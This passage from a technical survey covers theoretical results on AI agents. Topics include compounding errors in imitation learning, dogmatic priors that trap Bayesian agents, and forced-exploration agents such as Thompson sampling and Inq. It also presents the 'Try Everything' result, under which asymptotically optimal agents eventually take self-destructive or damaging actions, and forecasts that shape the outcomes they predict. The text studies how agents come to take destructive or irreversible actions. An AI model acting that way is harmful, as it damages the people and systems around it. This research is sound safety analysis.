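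With shared parameters, labels on the imitator's own states don't always help. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n, even if correcting a slip adds at most 1 to the loss. But in another of their examples, trying an action that leads to a state the mentor always avoids would reveal which policy the mentor is using, much as an untried action is informative for Rothschild's seller. Behaviour cloning has no data from that state, and nothing in DAgger directs the imitator there. An algorithm that deliberately visits it can match the mentor after a few episodes.

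Mentors who randomise are harder to imitate, and the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the learner may need a number of episodes proportional to T², even with shared parameters. That number falls back to order T if no single action changes the mentor's expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues varied T from 50 to 500 and scaled rewards so that the mentor's total reward stayed the same. As T grew, the imitator's shortfall barely changed for a simulated walking figure, shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, and grew slightly in a simple driving task. The shortfall rose clearly with T when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. The imitator always had the same neural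 network architecture as the mentor, so the experiments support the theory under realizability but don't test what happens without it.

### When no policy matches the mentor

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study that case for language models, which generate text in units called tokens. They measure error by the *squared Hellinger distance* between the model's distribution q over whole sequences and the true distribution p. This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all sequences and ranges from 0 to 2. If it is small, the generated texts are almost as good as real ones on any bounded measure of quality.

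The log loss can favour the wrong model. Suppose we are choosing between two models of texts that are 1000 tokens long. A sloppy model produces nonsense 4 per cent of the time and is otherwise perfect, so its excess log loss is −ln 0.96, or 0.041 nats per text. A model with a blind spot is perfect except after one prompt in 100,000, where it gives every correct token 1/150 of its true probability. That prompt adds 1000 × ln 150, or about 5000 nats, to its log loss, which averages 0.050 nats per text. In a small sample that prompt probably never appears, and next-token prediction selects the model with the blind spot. With enough texts for the average losses to settle near these values, it selects the sloppy model, even though the sloppy model's squared Hellinger distance from the truth is about 0.04 and the other model's is at most 0.00002.

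Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when no model makes a token more than W times too improbable. With enough data, the selected model's squared distance is at most a constant times T ln(W)/δ times that of the best available model, with probability at least 1 − δ. They can remove the 1/δ by training on separate parts of the data and comparing the results, but the factor of T remains. For any method that minimises a sum of losses over steps, they construct a problem in which the factor is at least proportional to T. The best model's squared distance in that problem is only 2^(−T), so it remains open whether the factor of T is also unavoidable at realistic error levels.

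The data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator compares policies on whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example, the blind spot could add at most 1 to the comparison, instead of 5000. This reduces the factor to a constant, but the method must search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple class of linear language models.

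### Continuous actions

The arguments so far use the rate at which the imitator and mentor choose different actions. If the action is a steering angle, the imitator almost never chooses exactly the mentor's angle, so the disagreement rate is 1 even when every error is tiny. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the distance between the two actions.

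They look at systems that seem forgiving. A small push to the state or the action has an effect that shrinks exponentially with time, both when the system runs by itself and when the mentor controls it. The mentor is deterministic, and its action varies smoothly with the state. Even so, they construct a family of such problems where small errors grow exponentially. Let e be the error that a learner can achieve on the mentor's states, up to a constant. If the imitator's policy is a smooth function of the current state, with or without random noise that is the same in every state, its extra cost in at least one problem of the family is at least a constant times

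1.05^T · e,

up to a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 2.3 million after 300.

As with Kosoy's traps, the proof uses two possible worlds. In each world, the mentor's policy keeps the system stable but would destabilise it in the other. The recordings don't reveal which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to imitate the mentor, and any smooth policy that matches the recordings closely enough destabilises the system in one of the worlds. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep it stable.

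Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this result. The imitator can commit to several actions at a time, or use a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. In simulations of their hard system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and committing to four or eight actions did better still, but applying no control at all eventually beat every learned policy. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the mentor's recordings cover a broad enough range of states. If the system can be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

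These results concern specially built problems. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its imitator showed no such growth over 500 steps. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on smoothness, stability and a small error on the mentor's states.

### Fresh copies of the world

All these guarantees concern episodes that start afresh. Foster and colleagues, Rohatgi and colleagues, and Simchowitz and colleagues all assume that every recorded episode is an independent sample from the same environment. Schapire (2010), in *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, proves that an imitator with error rate ε falls short of the mentor's value by an amount of order √ε. Cohen and colleagues point out that this result assumes only that the learner has repeated access to identical copies of the environment. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*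 (2025) treats the starting states as a design choice and investigates which ones make interactive training most efficient.

DAgger relies especially heavily on fresh starts because it has to make mistakes to discover them. Each time the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. With T = 1000, a 5 per cent chance of failure and constants of 1, the theorem for limited data requires about three million rounds, each with at least one new episode.

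An accurate simulator could supply the copies, but Cohen and colleagues, who built an imitator for worlds that never restart, doubt that such a simulator is always available. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

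## 2010–2015: Priors that stop a Bayesian agent from exploring

An agent that plans for itself doesn't need a mentor's recordings, but it relies on its prior to decide which actions are worth trying. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI would try enough of them to be *weakly asymptotically optimal* in the class of all computable environments. This means that the gap between the value of the agent's policy at each step and the best value still attainable from its current situation, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

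In *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can behave suboptimally, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. A journal paper on the subject, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, followed in 2013. Lattimore and Hutter found the result surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

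### The last exploratory trip

Leike gives a short proof. In a world μ, the agent can stay put and earn 1/2 at every step, or enter a corridor where it earns nothing until it returns to the starting point. The corridor is long enough that, if the agent enters at step t, the rewards after the trip make up at most 1/t of the total discounted value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trip starting at step 100 takes about 460 steps, and one starting at step 1,000 takes about 690.

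Suppose the agent keeps making such trips forever. At the start of each trip, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of that value must also tend to zero. Since μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight. If the prior weight is 1/1000, the agent always estimates that staying is worth at least 1/2000. Its estimate for another trip eventually falls below that, and the agent then prefers to stay, so it cannot keep making trips forever.

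A second world is identical to μ until after the last trip, but from then on, entering the corridor would give a reward of 1 at every subsequent step. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so in the second world it also stays where it is, and receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have received 1. Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The agent's list includes the second world and a similar world for every other date at which the corridor might change. The weights of all these worlds add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the worlds whose change is still to come shrinks towards zero as time passes, while what the agent loses by checking does not shrink. A longer horizon made Rothschild's seller less likely to abandon a strong market, but it doesn't help here because it also means a longer corridor.

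### A prior that threatens hell

Orseau's agent may explore for a long time before it stops. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen prior can prevent even the first exploratory action. They call it the *dogmatic prior* because it can make an agent follow any computable policy π by making it expect a bad outcome if it deviates.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. It then adds a punishing environment ν:

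- While every action so far is the one π would have taken, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ.
- From the first departure onwards, ν pays 0 at every step forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

A program can run π alongside the agent and compare their actions, so ν qualifies as a hypothesis. The dogmatic mixture ξ′ weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. For ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 10/11 and ξ has 1/11. Every environment in ξ keeps at least 1/11 of its old weight, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture and realizability still holds.

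ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so the odds between them stay at ten to one. A single positive reward after deviating from π would refute ν, but the agent has to deviate to receive it. In Fudenberg and Levine's terms, the agent's belief in hell is self-confirming.

Write v for the value that ξ expects from following π from now on. The agent then compares these values:

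| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Value of obeying π | Highest possible value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.909 | v | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.091 | v | 1 |
| Weighted average | | v | 0.091 |

The 1 in the last column is the largest value any policy can have, so it covers anything the agent might learn by departing and any reward it might then collect. If v is above 0.1, obeying is worth more than 0.1 and departing is worth at most 0.091, so the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. The same comparison works for every ε > 0, because departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

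In the earlier example, button A on the box always gives a reward of 0.5. Let π be the policy of always pressing A. Once ξ has learned A's reward, the agent never presses B, even if B would give 1. The agent deviates from π only when it expects a reward of less than about 0.1 from following π, and so has little to lose by deviating.

Leike's later version of the theorem pairs each environment with a punishing copy, so the result holds even if the mixture is not one of the hypotheses.

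A dogmatic prior can also make an agent fail at simple sequence prediction. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. Following π earns 1/3 on average, well above 0.1, so a far-sighted agent keeps following it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem. It soon learns which of π's guesses will be wrong, expects no reward from following π at those steps, and deviates. Leike and Hutter note that the threat of hell does not deter such an agent.

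Their other exception is an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes and plans further and further ahead. Leike adds that if the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even when it considers only these processes.

### Every policy is optimal for someone

Leike and Hutter deduce that a suitable prior can make AIXI perform almost exactly like any given computable policy π, in any environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 459 make up less than 1 per cent of the total value. Only finitely many histories are that short, so the expected value of π under ξ has a minimum across them. If ε is below that minimum, the agent copies π for at least 459 steps, and its total value differs from that of π by less than 0.01. The required ε may be extremely small, in which case almost all the prior weight is on the threat.

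This undermines the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is a policy's average value over computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same prior. But an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior. For some choices of the measure's universal prior, a policy that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

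Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy does better than a policy π in some environment. Then the two choose different actions after some history. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. The environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the argument works even if π is not computable.

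### An agent with no preferences

The *indifference prior* disables planning without any threat. It applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a universal machine that reads m random bits before each program. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action if the next of these bits is 1, then passes the result to the environment. Because the bits are random, the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever action the agent takes. The first m percepts therefore have the same probabilities under every policy, so every policy is optimal, and the agent's actions depend on how its program breaks ties.

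This machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and its design depends on m. If the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer holds.

Leike's thesis adds a prior aimed at AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs only programs that it can prove never overstate their future reward. The prior is defined by a machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs each program. If the machine found one, it would make the program claim an impossible reward. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, but by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore cannot verify any program, so it runs none.

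### The price of a bad prior in prediction

Solomonoff's prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, because the length of a process's shortest program depends on the programming language. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. By the *invariance theorem*, a universal machine can run another machine's programs using a compiler, so the shortest program for any process grows by at most the length of the compiler. A 100-bit compiler adds at most 100 ln 2, or about 69 nats, to the bound on total prediction error, however long the forecaster watches.

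AIXI has no such theorem, and Leike and Hutter's examples show that none can hold in general. Switching from ξ to the dogmatic mixture with ε = 0.1 divides the true environment's weight by at most 11, so it adds at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, to the bound on total prediction error. The same switch can make the agent with the two buttons lose half the available reward at every step.

The constant in the forecaster's error bound can still be large. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a deterministic sequence on some machine is longer than m bits, the usual bound doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. But a forecaster who keeps observing eventually recovers from a bad choice of machine, while an agent with a dogmatic prior may never recover.

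### Can anyone say which priors are natural?

Leike and Hutter accept that the machines behind these priors "should be considered unnatural", and suggest that the examples could guide the search for a natural one. But it is hard to find a criterion that excludes the unnatural machines. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter compilers making a simulation more likely. If this process settled into a stable distribution over machines, that distribution would favour some machines over others without anyone having to choose, but Müller found that no stable distribution exists.

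Another proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with only four extra bits. In the other direction, the compiler must contain a description of π and ε, plus a fixed overhead. A limit on compiler length would therefore exclude policies that need a long description, but would do little against a simple dogma such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter's own objection is that somebody still has to choose the reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

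This does not make all priors equally bad, and the theorems don't establish how common harmful ones are among those a designer might plausibly choose. In the LessWrong thread about the paper, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant allowed that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and the participants then discussed whether anyone could define it. Someone suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, each person may have their own right prior, which designers could somehow extract and build into a machine. The choice of prior would then depend on facts about a particular person instead of a mathematical criterion, and the participants had no method for extracting those facts.

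Later authors have mostly accepted that a Bayesian agent's behaviour depends on its prior. A contributor to the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* observes that almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior, so little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter (2025), still find that Bayesian exploration is often too weak to overcome dogmatic beliefs. They extend the result to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their convergence theorem guarantees that each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal by the agent's own beliefs, a condition that a dogmatic agent's policy already meets.

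Discouraging exploration may also make an agent safer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a Bayesian agent that considers rewards far below any it actually receives and hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls too low.

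## 2011–2020: Forced exploration and the damage it risks

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring too soon, but a designer can add a rule that makes it explore anyway. Between 2011 and 2019, researchers found several such rules. With some of them, the agent eventually acts about as well as anyone could from the position it has reached, in every computable environment.

### A standard that forgives past damage

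Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of this goal in 2011. Both concern the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still attainable from its present history, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. Weak asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks, requires only that the gap's average over time tend to zero.

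Under both versions, what the agent has already lost doesn't count. In each of Kosoy's two worlds, one of two actions leads to a permanent trap. An agent could choose its first action by tossing a coin and repeat it if the reward is 1. Half the time it lands in the trap, where no policy can get any reward, so its gap is zero. The other half of the time it gets the maximum reward forever. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, although its expected regret grows linearly. Lattimore and Hutter point out this weakness themselves and consider it unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

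Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. As in Leike's proof about the corridor, an agent, Bayesian or not, must eventually stop running long tests that sacrifice reward, and can then miss a large reward. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can simulate the policy and reward only the actions the policy would not take.

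Whether a policy can be weakly optimal also depends on how patient the agent is. Lattimore and Hutter give a discount function under which, at any step t, half the remaining value lies beyond step 2t. A reward may then appear only after a test that lasts as long as the agent's life so far, and repeating such tests would ruin the agent's average performance. With this discount function, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

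With a fixed discount factor, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps an ordered list of all deterministic computable environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions lasting about ln n steps. Eventually a burst matches the best policy for the true environment for long enough to refute a seriously misleading model, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. If a burst must reproduce a particular sequence of 20 actions with two options each, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, but the agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps and about seven more by its billionth.

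### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed a less haphazard method in 1933 for choosing between slot machines. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter adapt it to any countable list of environments, including random ones:

1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one *effective horizon*, a stretch that contains all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted value. The permitted fraction shrinks towards zero over time.
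3. It updates the weights using the percepts it received and draws again.

The box with two buttons shows how Thompson sampling differs from Bayesian planning. The hypothesis that button B gives a reward of 1 has a weight of 0.1, so the agent draws it one time in ten and presses B. After 44 draws, the chance that it has never pressed B is below 1 per cent. When the alternative hypothesis was that B breaks the box, the Bayesian planner never pressed B, but Thompson sampling still presses it with the same probability.

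The theorem covers every environment on the list with positive prior weight, and it states that the expected gap tends to zero. For the proof, let ρ be a hypothesis whose weight does not vanish. The agent draws ρ again and again, so it keeps following ρ's best policy. The on-policy guarantee then makes the surviving hypotheses agree about what that policy leads to. The true environment's weight doesn't vanish either, so they also come to agree about the truly best policy. This gives a chain:

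true value of the best policy ≈ its value under ρ ≤ value under ρ of ρ's own best policy ≈ true value of ρ's best policy.

Whichever surviving hypothesis the agent draws, it therefore loses very little by acting on it.

Even if the expected gap converges to zero, an agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided their probability tends to zero. Leike and his co-authors give an example in which Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. The agent can always earn 1/2 per step, but a side path might start leading to something better after some unknown date. The agent tries the path infinitely often. Each time, it would do better to turn back after the first step, which earns nothing, but it keeps going because it is committed to the hypothesis it drew. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap after that first step is at least 0.045. Leike and his co-authors leave open whether Thompson sampling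 is weakly optimal, although later papers describe it that way.

Thompson sampling can also incur high regret. Suppose a slot machine has 1,001 levers and there are 1,000 hypotheses about what they pay. The first lever pays 0.999 under every hypothesis. Under each hypothesis, a different one of the remaining levers pays 1 and the others pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps pulling the first lever and has a regret of 1 after 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the one that pays 1, for a regret of about 500.

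### When Thompson sampling has sublinear regret

Regret includes the damage that asymptotic optimality ignores, so bounding it requires a recoverable environment. Leike and his co-authors prove that in such an environment, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The proof works for any agent whose expected gap from the optimal value tends to zero, but it doesn't give a rate for the regret's growth.

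Recoverability requires the loss from past mistakes to shrink to zero, and whether it does depends on the discount function as well as the world. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, a mistake that takes ten steps without reward to undo loses nearly 10 per cent of the value still available, however old the agent is. A world where such mistakes remain possible is therefore not recoverable in the formal sense. If the discount weight at step t is instead e^(−√t)/√t, the agent's planning horizon grows with age, and the same ten steps lose about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million. With a growing horizon, every world with finitely many states in which the agent can always find its way back is recoverable.

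Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true environment can have linear regret. If it discounts the future, it may take a good reward now even if that leads to a trap later.

### Inq: exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem did not rule out randomised policies. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, but that probability tends to zero, so exploration eventually barely reduces its expected future reward. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) construct a randomised agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

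Inq plans *expeditions*. An expedition of m steps specifies an action for every situation that could arise during those steps. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected *information gain*, which is the KL divergence between the posterior weights at its end and those at its start. It then chooses its action as follows:

- It takes the next action of an m-step expedition, which may have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η times that expedition's expected information gain. The designer sets the constant η.
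- With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximises expected reward under the mixture.

The limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue. For a three-step expedition, the limit is 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing all three steps is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent had to finish long expeditions, the value of its policy would plummet infinitely often.

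On the box with two buttons, pressing B once reveals which hypothesis is true, so the expected information gain is 0.325 nats. With η = 1, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq press B on its first step with probability 0.325. Once Inq has pressed B, it has nothing left to learn and stops exploring. If B might break the box, the expected gain is still 0.325 nats, because information gain does not include what the agent would lose.

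By the theorem, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if the true environment has positive prior weight, the effective horizon stays bounded (as it does with a fixed discount factor), and the prior has finite *entropy*. Finite entropy means that the sum of w ln(1/w) over all hypotheses is finite. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by making the prior weights fall slightly faster with program length than Solomonoff's do.

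Finite entropy limits how much information Inq can expect to gain. If its exploration probability exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Inq would complete informative expeditions infinitely often and its expected information gain would be infinite, which is impossible. So even the most informative expedition of any given length is eventually expected to yield almost no information. The mixture's predictions must then be nearly correct for every plan of that length, including plans that Inq does not follow. Inq therefore has the off-policy accuracy that a Bayesian planner lacks, but only from the situations it reaches.

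The proof guarantees very little over any realistic period. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and η = 1, its bound allows about 2 × 10³⁸ steps on which the probability of starting a ten-step expedition is at its maximum. For the class of all computable environments, Inq is also incomputable, as any strongly optimal agent must be.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in grid worlds without traps, where one cell gave a reward on three visits in four. Inq and Thompson sampling performed similarly on a 10 × 10 grid. Inq did better on a 20 × 20 grid, probably because Thompson sampling often drew a hypothesis in which the reward was beyond its six-step planning horizon, and then moved at random.

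### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what such thorough exploration does in a dangerous world. They recall that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle such a question.

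Their proof assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 as time goes on (the *No Heaven Assumption*). Value depends on all expected future rewards, so the agent may still receive the top reward infinitely often.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent stands on a roof infinitely often and never jumps. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the first jump, after which every reward is 1. The second world is computable if the real one is, so the agent must become optimal there too. Since it never jumps, it has the same experiences in both worlds. But in the second world, jumping would give a value of 1 at every visit to the roof, while the No Heaven Assumption keeps the agent's value below 1 by a fixed margin. The gap therefore does not tend to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

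The same argument works if the agent has already jumped a hundred times, because the reward could come with the next jump. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument one step at a time to prove the "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma applies to any computable deterministic policy, any number of steps, and any kind of situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often. With probability 1, the agent follows that policy for that many steps from such a situation infinitely often.

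The main theorem follows quickly from the lemma. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some situation of this kind keeps recurring, and some computable policy, followed from there for a fixed number of steps, causes the event with at least a fixed positive probability. By the lemma, the agent tries such a policy infinitely many times. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of causing the event, the chance that it has happened exceeds 99 per cent after about 4,600 attempts. So with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for a weakly optimal agent and events whose opportunities recur on a positive fraction of steps.

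One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. They call the agent "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself and would lose them only by losing much of its capacity. Calling the agent incapacitated is an interpretation, because an external safeguard, such as a railing around a roof, could also make destruction inaccessible, and the theorem does not distinguish the two cases.

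They also tested Inq, Thompson sampling and a third exploring agent, BayesExp, on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into a trap.

### What would avoid the damage

In the roof argument, the agent must do well in a world where the next jump brings endless reward. Nothing it sees before jumping can rule out that world, and asymptotic optimality applies to every hypothesis the agent considers, however small its weight. Making that hypothesis less likely therefore only delays the jump. If its weight under Thompson sampling stays at one in a million, the agent will sample it after about a million draws on average.

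Limiting the agent to a finite class of environments does not remove the risk of a fatal action. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) construct an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step for any finite class. It does not need to keep trying everything forever, but a single trial of a fatal action is enough to do the damage. The box with two buttons has only two hypotheses. If the generous hypothesis is true, an agent that never presses B has a permanent gap of 0.5. Any agent that is asymptotically optimal under both hypotheses must therefore eventually press B, even if doing so breaks the box.

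Prior knowledge removes the obligation to explore only if it justifies excluding from the agent's model class the hypothesis that an untried action leads to heaven. If the designer excludes that hypothesis and it is true, realizability fails and the agent may miss the reward forever. Knowing that the real world contains no heaven is not enough by itself, because the agent must still do well in the hypothetical worlds that contain one. Dropping the No Heaven Assumption does not protect the known agents either. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even without it. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps drawing the hypothesis that an action leads to heaven until it has tried the action.

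The alternative is to give up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the date never coming, and another trial is worth at most 0.455, so it stops. It may miss the higher reward, but if the second action were dangerous, stopping would protect it. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable in light of their theorem. However, it doesn't guarantee safety because it depends on the prior, and a dogmatic prior can make an agent persist in a harmful policy as easily as in a safe one.

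A more dependable goal is to do at least as well as a mentor who handles all the exploration. In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen gives the reason: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The 2020 paper compares this with raising children, where parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. A participant in the discussion observed that toddlers who are protected from dangerous plants and animals still learn enough to become capable adults.

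## 2012–2023: Scoring predictions only when nobody reads them

A designer who wants to avoid dangerous exploration could build a system that never acts and only answers questions. AI theorists call such a system an *oracle*, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in 2012. An oracle that forecasts the weather is a passive forecaster, so the mixture's bound on total error applies to it. But people often act on forecasts, and if their actions affect the outcome, the forecast is itself an action because it influences what it predicts.

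### Forecasts that make themselves true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run depends on the published forecast p. In the example it is

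f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is *self-consistent* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it. This is true of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper prints any one of these, the bank's chance of a run is the number printed.

The KL divergence between forecast and truth is zero in both cases, so a limit on prediction error gives no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank over the one that probably ruins it. Scoring the forecasts doesn't help either. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who gave probability q to the actual outcome scores 2q − q² − (1 − q)², so the expected score is 0.82 for both 10 and 90 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is just as accurate, but its expected score is only 0.52 because it leaves the outcome harder to predict.

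If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced, what is likely to happen to the bank depends on the first forecast. Starting from 59 per cent, the forecasts fall to 10 per cent, and starting from 61 per cent, they rise to 90 per cent.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a related effect in an experiment where people chose between taking one box and taking two. The AI followed a fixed policy and never updated its predictions. When it consistently predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because people changed their behaviour. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same when it consistently predicted one box.

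### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such effects. They call a prediction *performative* if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the high rate then makes default more likely. Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

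PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is scored on the data it brings about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, if the forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + θ for the coin's favoured side, that side comes up with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The only stable forecast is 75 per cent, which matches the resulting probability and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 83.3 per cent, although the favoured side then comes up only 76.7 per cent of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error to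 0.1833.

Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that the previous model brought about, deploy it, and repeat. A coin forecaster who starts at 70 per cent moves to 74, then 74.8, and approaches the stable forecast of 75.

The convergence theorem for this process uses three constants. D(θ) moves by at most ε, called the sensitivity, per unit of change in θ. The loss has curvature of at least γ, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in θ or in the data. Under these assumptions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

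When a model forecasts a single number and the loss is squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the bank example, the probability of a run can change by almost 1.25 points for each one-point change in the forecast, so the theorem does not apply, and there are several stable forecasts.

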